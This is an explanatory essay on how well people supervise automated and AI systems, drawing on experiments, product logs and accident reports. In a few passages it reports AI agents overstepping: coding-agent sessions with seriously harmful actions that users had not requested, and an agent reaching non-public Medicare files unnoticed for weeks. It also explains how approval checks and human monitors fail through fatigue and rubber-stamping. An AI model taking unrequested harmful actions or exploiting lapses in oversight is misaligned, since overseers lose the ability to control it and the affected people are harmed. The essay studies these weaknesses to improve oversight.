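A better test would be simple. A welfare office could train half of its clerks in January, then plant claims with errors among everyone's work in February and again in July. Some of the errors would be kinds the course had covered, and others would be new. The office would also have to count how many sound claims each group rejected.

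### When an update makes the training wrong

Even a clerk who remembers her training perfectly may find that it no longer applies after the developer changes the software. Gagan Bansal and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an update can make an AI more accurate while making the person who works with it less accurate.

Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are typed and 20 are handwritten. The software gets every typed claim right and every handwritten one wrong. The clerk has learned this, so she accepts its answers on typed claims and decides the handwritten ones herself. She gets 18 of those 20 right, so together they get 98 of the 100 right.

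The developer then releases a new version that reads handwriting perfectly but now gets the claims from self-employed people wrong. There are ten of these, all typed. The software's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but the clerk goes on working as before.

| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, clerk retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's accuracy alone | 80% | 90% | 90% |
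| Claims the clerk decides herself | 20 handwritten | 20 handwritten | 10 self-employed |
| Right among those | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Right among those she accepts | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 90 of 90 |
| Total right | 98 | 88 | 99 |

The new software makes half as many mistakes, but the number of wrong decisions that reach claimants has risen from two to twelve. If the clerk learns where the new errors are, she can do slightly better than before the update. She would not learn this from an announcement that accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, and she might check less because of it.

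Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of how far an update preserves what people have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In our example, compatibility is 70 ÷ 80 = 87.5%. Another update might keep all 80 typed claims right and fix ten of the handwritten ones. Its accuracy would also be 90%, but its compatibility would be 100%, and the clerk would still get 98 claims right without retraining.

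In experiments with a simulated AI, people learned through trial and error when it was likely to be wrong. An update that made the AI more accurate overall could then lower the performance of the person and the AI together if it introduced errors where the old version had been right. Ordinary retraining on more data often produced such updates. A developer can reduce the problem by penalising new errors more heavily during training, though this usually makes the AI somewhat less accurate.

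The measure gives every new error the same weight, although an error does little harm on a claim that the clerk always checks. An office that knows its clerks' habits could count only the errors on claims they always accept, since those go uncorrected.

The National Academies similarly warned that people's training would need constant reassessment as AI systems learned new skills. For an office, the simplest precaution is to run the old and new versions on the same old claims and list those that only the new version gets wrong, which can then be used in the next lesson. The office won't know to do this if the developer changes the software without telling anyone.

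### Training the machine to fit the person

Developers can also adapt the machine to people. Much of the research on this uses cooperative games, in which a person and a program share a score.

In the card game Hanabi, each player can see everyone's cards except her own. Players may give each other only a few brief hints, so a good player has to work out why her partner chose a particular one. In a study published in 2021, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and colleagues paired people with two Hanabi programs. One followed rules written by a programmer. The other had learned the game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. Its training method was designed to make it cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

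Scores with the two programs did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the one with written rules and generally had a negative view of the other as a teammate.

A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed this. It could matter a great deal at work, where people can often avoid a partner they dislike. But a supervisor's preference for a program isn't evidence that she will catch more errors, because she may prefer one whose mistakes are easy to overlook.

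In Overcooked, another game popular with researchers, two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen and have to avoid getting in each other's way. Micah Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that programs that had trained only with copies of themselves did very well together and much worse with people. They had learned to play with a partner who always made the move they would have made. Carroll and colleagues then recorded people playing and built a model that imitated them. A new program trained with that model as its partner played better with people than the earlier programs had.

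Recordings of people may not be necessary for training a program to work with them. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind trained a program with many different artificial partners, including some that had barely learned the game. It did better with people than a program trained with a model of human play, presumably because it had learned to cope with many kinds of partner.

Chang, Jensen and Gombolay found that leading methods based on imitation or reinforcement learning produced brittle partners in the cooking game Overcooked. These partners tended to work separately from the person instead of cooperating. A pair can get a respectable score this way if one cook makes the soup and the other stays out of the way. Chang and colleagues instead let people reprogram, between rounds, a partner whose program was simple enough to read. A person has to learn how the partner works before changing it, so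 both adapt.

Adapting the machine is practical because an office can copy an adapted program as often as it likes, whereas it has to train each new clerk. But a program that suits the average clerk may not suit a particular one, and if it keeps adapting to her, she will have to keep relearning what it does.

These games also leave out most of what a supervisor does. The person and the program share a goal, and the person never has to decide whether to let the program continue. A program that adjusts smoothly to a person's mistakes could even make supervision harder, as the autopilot did when its corrections hid a failing engine.

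### Choosing the right people

If training has limited effects, employers might do better by selecting people who are naturally good at supervising machines, but there is much less evidence on how to identify these people than on training.

Experience with machine learning did not clearly help people predict what the AI would do in Bowers and colleagues' study. Among people who had read the manual or practised with the AI, those with such experience scored 1.45 out of 3 on the prediction questions, and those without it scored 2.11. Among people given only basic instructions, those with experience scored higher, 1.69 against 1.14, though that difference could be due to chance. Bowers and colleagues suspect that experienced people applied what they knew about other systems to one that worked differently. In Wu and colleagues' second study, which had only five participants, experience with video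 games, programming and chatbots seemed unrelated to how much people used the agent.

Skill at the underlying task is a better qualification, at least for some jobs, but it doesn't guarantee that people will catch the machine's mistakes. Advanced programmers fixed far more of a coding agent's hidden defects than beginners did. However, Reichenbach and colleagues required students to pass a 45-minute test of finding and repairing faults by hand before joining their experiment, and a fifth of those who had never seen the assistant fail still accepted its wrong diagnosis.

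A trial shift might reveal problems that a list of qualifications would not. In a game run by Bowers and colleagues, seven of the sixty players gave the AI so many detailed instructions that they neglected their own aircraft. Several became overwhelmed or lost a lot of health points, and some failed the round. The researchers want to know whether particular personality traits predict this behavior, and whether people with those traits are common in dangerous occupations.

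The people in these experiments were an unusual selection. Bowers and colleagues recruited only people who played or had played video games, and the students in the Berlin experiments were engineers in their twenties. An employer choosing a supervisor would learn more by having candidates supervise the actual software for a day, with some planted errors. Even then, the result would only show how carefully candidates check when they are trying to get the job, and they may check quite differently after two uneventful years.

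## Evidence from systems in everyday use

People in experiments know they are being tested, so researchers also study how people supervise machines in their ordinary work, using software logs, hospital records and long periods of observation. These sources capture real behaviour over months or years, but they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. They also rarely establish what caused the behaviour, because people usually choose for themselves when and how to use the machine.

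### Approving a coding agent's commands

Some of the largest records come from Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file, so the user was in the loop for each of these actions. A user who turned on automatic approval was on the loop instead, because the agent then kept working unless she interrupted it.

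Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests without reading them, but the approval rate can't establish this. If 1% of the requested commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests, only one percentage point fewer than someone who approves everything.

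Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but a much smaller share of its individual commands. They may read plans more carefully. They may also have more to disagree with, since a plan can be safe and still not be what they wanted.

Anthropic then tested how well people check permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

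An automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, though, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could delete her own database. The comparison also leaves out safe commands that the check would block by mistake. And Anthropic was reporting on its own product, in a post defending its decision to make the automatic check the default. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier post, which described a version that missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. It conceded there that the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

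The post defending the new default also compares manual approval with the automatic check in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose which mode to use. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions could contain more harm even if approving each step had prevented some of it.

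The default changed on 14 August for subscribers to several paid plans. The check now lets most actions through, and the user goes back to approving actions only after it has blocked three in a row or twenty in a session. Many users had already stopped approving actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Careless or watchful?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they used it in over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work, typically about 45 seconds), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

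Anthropic thinks the more likely reading is that people stop approving each step and start monitoring the agent instead, and it takes the extra interruptions as a sign of this. Another reading is that people grow careless as they get used to the agent.

The extra interruptions are weak evidence. A user who approves every command can stop the agent by refusing the next one. Once she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt it instead, so her interruptions could rise even if she watches less than before. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the user had enough help already or wanted to do the next step herself. (Anthropic had Claude, its own model, sort the reasons.)

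People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. They liked the product enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time and collect different data:

| What to measure | If users grow careless | If users switch to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and interruptions combined, per hour of the agent's work | They fall | They stay level or rise |
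| When people interrupt | Mostly after the damage, or when the agent is stuck | Often before the harmful step |
| Planted dangerous actions during automatic approval | People stop fewer than they did as beginners | People stop at least as many |

The planted actions would be the most informative measure, because the number of refusals and interruptions can also fall when the agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because less went wrong.

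On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These questions help a supervisor who would not have noticed a problem, but only if the agent asks at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not.

### More code for the same reviewers

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main version. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to track 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

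The company nearly doubled its output after ten months. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew with continued use. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The study compared each developer with their own earlier record because early adopters were already more productive. Developers still chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

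Each reviewer's load doubled as well. Within months of the announcement, automated reviews covered more of the pull requests than human reviews did. Human reviewers increasingly approved without comment.

The share of pull requests that developers later reversed hardly changed, and neither did the rate of fixes after merging. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or human review had never caught much. But the lighter review may still have done harm, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices that it is faulty. The number of known faulty changes can also rise while the rate stays the same. If the company reversed 2% of its changes before and after (an invented figure), going from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 would raise that number from 20 to 40.

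In the projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined, the share of agent-written pull requests that nobody reviewed fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written ones. Projects that skipped some reviews skipped them much more often for agents' tests than for their bug fixes, possibly because reviewers were saving their attention for riskier changes.

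However, a review can be very brief. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level where programmers had used AI, and to 46% where there was no sign of AI use. The drop in the second group suggests that busier reviewers have less time for everyone's code, although some of those programmers may have used AI without leaving a trace. In the interviews and survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. None of these sources counts the defects that reviewers missed.

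### Eight tutors and 2,493 conversations

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), eight tutors on a university statistics course described over three months what it was like to supervise an AI assistant, which an employer can't learn from logs. Their 159 students used the assistant to discuss exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five of the anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

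The tutors were on the loop, but asynchronously, because they read conversations after they had ended. If every tutor had read five interactions a week for twelve weeks, with no overlap, they would have covered 480 of the 2,493, or about a fifth.

After six weeks the tutors called the work boring and tiring. They also couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect, and for the first two months it had none, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before students saw any changes. In week nine the researchers introduced six changes:

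| Change | What it allowed | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choosing conversations by length and similar criteria | More control and less monotony |
| Peer sharing | Showing a conversation to the other tutors with a comment | A sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Receiving comments on their own feedback | Helpful, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Setting a conversation aside | Few had much to say about it, though one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
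| Student messaging | Writing to the student concerned | A more direct way to fix a problem, but students couldn't reply |
| New instructions for the assistant | Seeing the assistant change, once, in response to their feedback | Made the work feel more worthwhile, but they wanted it to happen continually |

Seven of the eight tutors then reported feeling more competent at the task, and the eighth reported no change. They still doubted that their feedback mattered. They praised peer sharing, but all but one rated the work as sociable as before or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature made the tutors notice what the job had lacked.

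The tutors used the new version for only about three weeks, and the study had no comparison group. It also did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes. The filter could even have led them to catch fewer, since they used it to find the most interesting conversations and the assistant may make its worst errors in dull ones.

Measuring the tutors' accuracy would have been difficult anyway, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. One tutor realised they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and as good in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that the teaching team has to solve this by setting a standard, for instance on how much of a solution the assistant may give away, and that a better screen can't do it. Without a standard, nobody can say whether a tutor missed an error.

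### Recruiters who check the algorithm's list first

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023 they have first seen a list of 100 candidates from an algorithm, which they can use or ignore. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months to see which method treated women and men most equally. (Kaya works for Jobindex.) They used a simple ratio:

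gender ratio = share of women in the database whom recruiters contact ÷ share of men whom they contact

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. If recruiters contact 10 in every 1,000 men but only 8 in every 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.8.

| Who picks the candidates | Average gender ratio |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skip the algorithm's list | 0.813 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who look at the list, then search for themselves | 0.854 |

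The figure for the algorithm alone is hypothetical, because at Jobindex a recruiter always decides whom to contact. It shows what would have happened if the company had written to the top names on each list.

The recruiters corrected some of the algorithm's imbalance. Among the candidates they contacted from its list, the ratio was 0.791. In the searches they made afterwards, it was 0.876, higher than for recruiters who had skipped the list. Kaya and Bogers think looking at the recommendations improved the later searches, though they can't say how.

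Differences between vacancies may also explain part of the gain. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, partly based on industry and difficulty. Where they used it, the algorithm's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.699 across all vacancies, so these vacancies were slightly more balanced before any recruiter had done anything.

The paper also gives the gap between recruiters with and without the list as 0.063, but the averages it reports differ by 0.041. The larger number matches the gap for the later searches alone. This discrepancy makes it hard to know what the reported statistical test for the combined method compared.

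In Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Here the combination seems to have done better, but on a different measure, the balance of women and men among the candidates it found. Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs, so the study can't show whether those candidates were better.

### Did endoscopists lose their skill?

Bainbridge warned that people who leave a task to a machine lose practice at it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

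*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI software before and after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. After the introduction, the centres used the software on some dates but not on others. Doctors working without it found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

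The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Because the date determined whether they had the software, they couldn't save it for the difficult patients. But every centre in the study introduced the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those done with the software, and doctors in a hurry may find fewer growths.

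With the software, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is also lower than their rate before the software was introduced. If the software helps at all, something else had made detection harder or adenomas rarer. Doctors may have lost skill that the software only partly made up for, or the workload or mix of patients may have changed.

Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, which might be easier to reverse. A hospital could tell a habit from a lost skill by withdrawing the software and seeing how quickly detection recovers. Ideally, researchers would introduce the software at randomly chosen hospitals and track unaided detection both there and at the others.

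### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents face the same danger. An overseer has to stay alert, think critically and know the underlying work. They say that long use of AI weakens all of these abilities, so supervising AI makes people worse at supervising it.

They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train systems on signals of user approval. Tired overseers tend to approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so training could favour such plans, which are harder to scrutinise. The next overseer would then find it even easier to approve a bad one.

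This position paper presents no new data, and its central claim covers several problems that need different evidence. Tiredness lasts hours, a habit of clicking "approve" may last until the next unpleasant surprise, and a lost skill may take months to rebuild. The evidence is best for the short-term problems. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests than at the start, but this isn't evidence of lost skill, because people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within one session.

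The evidence for lasting damage is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports from developers and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Brain activity during essay-writing is weak evidence of whether someone can catch an agent's mistake a month later. The colonoscopy study is more relevant, but it has the problems described above. Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with coding agents made no detectable difference to how many hidden defects people fixed, although their study was small.

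The reviewers in He and colleagues' study may have commented less simply because they had twice as many pull requests to check, even if their judgment was as good as ever. In that case, they would need fewer pull requests or more colleagues rather than exercises to restore their skills.

The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it only "potential" and give no example from a deployed system. A developer could look for it by checking whether people approve more of the plans from each new version of an agent but catch fewer of the errors planted in them.

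Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as its plan unfolds. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it does not show that they can't adapt.

Most of their remedies make sense even if the damage turns out to be temporary. They suggest that people review related changes in batches instead of approving each command, and that overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Missing a planted error could trigger a break or retraining. However, they warn that tracking reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge reviewers' performance. Reviewers who feared that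 might focus on spotting the planted errors instead of the real ones.

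## What accident investigations show about supervisors

After a fatal accident, investigators may spend years reconstructing a few minutes from flight recorders, video and interviews, so their reports can describe what one supervisor saw and did in far more detail than a software log or a hospital record. But the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often supervisors fail.

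### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires at aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, so she is in the loop. In automatic mode the system fires unless she stops it, so she is on the loop. She can also abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley is an Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of how Patriot crews performed in Iraq.

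During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. (In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery. Nobody was hurt.)

Early on 23 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and launched.

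The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. It found that almost everything that might have corrected the crew had failed:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a bomber coming in to land.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
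- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft could answer.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

The crew could decide whether to fire, but nearly all their evidence about the target came from the Patriot itself.

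The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the system was ready to fire. The difference matters because in a minute the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery what it could see, while in ten seconds they could have done little more than send the challenge.

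It is surprisingly hard to establish whether this crew was in or on the loop. In the British account the crew challenged the track and then launched, which would put them in the loop. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". Course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) also put the shootdowns in automatic mode, though only as something people believed. The British account is probably the best source on this point, because the inquiry had witness statements and shared information with the American investigators. (It lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but by this it means that the battery was cut off from headquarters.)

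If the crew did have to approve the shot, the approval step gave the Tornado little protection.

### An approval given by accident

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before a Patriot fired. According to Hawley, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot in the rush, and the first available launcher fired. Near its destination the missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit a nearby F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant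 Nathan White.

By Baum and Laux's definition, the tactical director was in the loop because no missile could launch without an order like his, but he didn't realise he was approving a launch. An approval step can't protect anyone if the approver doesn't know which of his actions counts as approval.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different account from US Central Command. In this version, one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and headquarters marked it as one. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading toward the battery. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and headquarters deliberately ordered two missiles launched. The two accounts would be consistent if Central Command treated the order to ready the launchers as an order to fire, but that is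 a guess.

The batteries' agreement may have been very weak evidence of a missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If this happened on 2 April, the second battery repeated the first one's error, and headquarters mistook it for confirmation.

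### Trained to trust the system

The Patriot did well at its main job, defending against ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, over 4,000 for each of those missiles.

This ratio makes an alarm much less trustworthy than the system's accuracy suggests. Suppose, hypothetically, that the Patriot mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Crews would then get about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false, even though the system classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly.

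According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats more than those Iraq actually had, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites a briefing in which the Army conceded that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

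The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training for its "rote drills". Hawley explains that crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment. They became good at the routine and took this to mean they were ready for combat. Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

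Better training might have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, and a crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited. *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. That seems too pessimistic for the Tornado, but waiting would have been a terrible decision if the target had been a real missile, and the crew could not tell whether it was.

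Many of the causes lay outside the crew's control. The Defense Science Board noted that the electronic challenge had performed badly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon bought software. The contractor settled the design early and soldiers tested it only near the end, when changes were too expensive, so operators had to cope with whatever the system did badly. Bainbridge had described the same problem in industrial plants twenty years earlier.

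The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army changed its training, and crews now learn to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that when soldiers tested new software in 2006, many of the same human problems reappeared, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too common. The soldiers had completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance. By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone who supervises such a system, and thought it unreasonable to expect people to do the job reliably.

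### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. She was on the loop, because the car drove by default and she could take over at any time by steering or braking.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

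| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looked down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Still looked down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision, but held back from braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
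| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Took the steering wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had introduced the one-second pause so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the car gave the operator no warning during that second. Uber had also set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

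The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second. It was roughly 110 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her and 4 metres away when it sounded the alert, too late for anyone to react.

The NTSB concluded that, even without the alert, an attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television programme.

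Uber had trained its operators and forbidden them to use their phones while driving. Until the autumn before the crash, it had also put a second person in each car, who might have noticed the operator looking at a phone. A camera recorded the operator's face, but managers rarely checked the video. An operator could therefore look away every night without consequence, and each uneventful trip would make looking away seem safer.

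The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of self-driving tests and noted that Herzberg was impaired by drugs and crossing outside a crosswalk.

The two Patriot crews had too little information to check the machine. Vasquez could see the road and brake, and the main thing Uber failed to give her was a reason to expect that someone would notice if she stopped looking.

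### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

Shortly after 02:10 UTC, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings differed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The captain had just gone to rest. One of the two co-pilots took the controls at 35,000 feet, at night, near a storm.

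At that point, the crew only needed to hold a steady attitude and engine power until the readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots worked out what was wrong. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, with the nose still up.

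The crew had no display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which would have shown the stall directly. The stall warning was also misleading at times. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the warning stopped. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again.

The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to respond to unreliable airspeed readings there. Pilots practised recovering from an approach to a stall mainly at low altitude, where the aircraft handles differently. The autopilot did nearly all the flying at high altitude and handed over control only when the data it relied on had failed, a combination Bainbridge had warned about.

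The crew had over four minutes, far longer than Vasquez or the Patriot crews, but the extra time helped little because they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. In laboratory experiments, too, people who have only been monitoring automation recover more slowly when it fails.

Pilots have handled such handovers before. The BEA also studied about a dozen earlier flights on which similar aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. Those crews did not always follow the procedure either, but they kept control.

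### A delay of at least six weeks

Sometimes nobody finds out in time to react. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least 44 days later.

Anyone who found out in August what the agent did in June was at best an asynchronous supervisor, no matter how many people at the company had the authority to stop it. The dates alone don't show whether someone was meant to be watching, or whether anyone watching would have recognised the problem.

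### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the operator of an automated system can be blamed for an accident despite having little control over what the machine did. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The crash of Air France Flight 447 is one of her main examples.

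There are two parts to this claim. The person must have had little control, and must take most of the blame. The accidents here fit it unevenly:

| Accident | What happened to the people closest to the machine | What happened to the organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | No charges or discipline | The British inquiry criticised the software's criteria, the training and the planning |
| F/A-18 | The Army board recommended a reprimand; Central Command later announced no discipline | The Army kept the Patriot and changed its training |
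| Tempe | Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation | A prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber in 2019; Uber settled with the family |
| Air France 447 | The pilots died | Air France and Airbus stood trial for manslaughter; a court acquitted them in 2023 and prosecutors appealed |

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew had followed the rules, which were part of the problem. Elish's argument would lead us to expect the Patriot crews to take the blame, because they had the least control. In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board did single out the tactical director. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

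The Tempe crash fits the legal half of the argument well, since Vasquez, the operator, was convicted of a crime and Uber was not. The other half, about control, is harder to apply. Vasquez could not change the software or put a second person in the car, but she had a good deal of control and used it badly by not watching the road. It seems fair to hold her responsible, but Uber had also designed her job badly, so she does not seem to be the only one who deserved a conviction.

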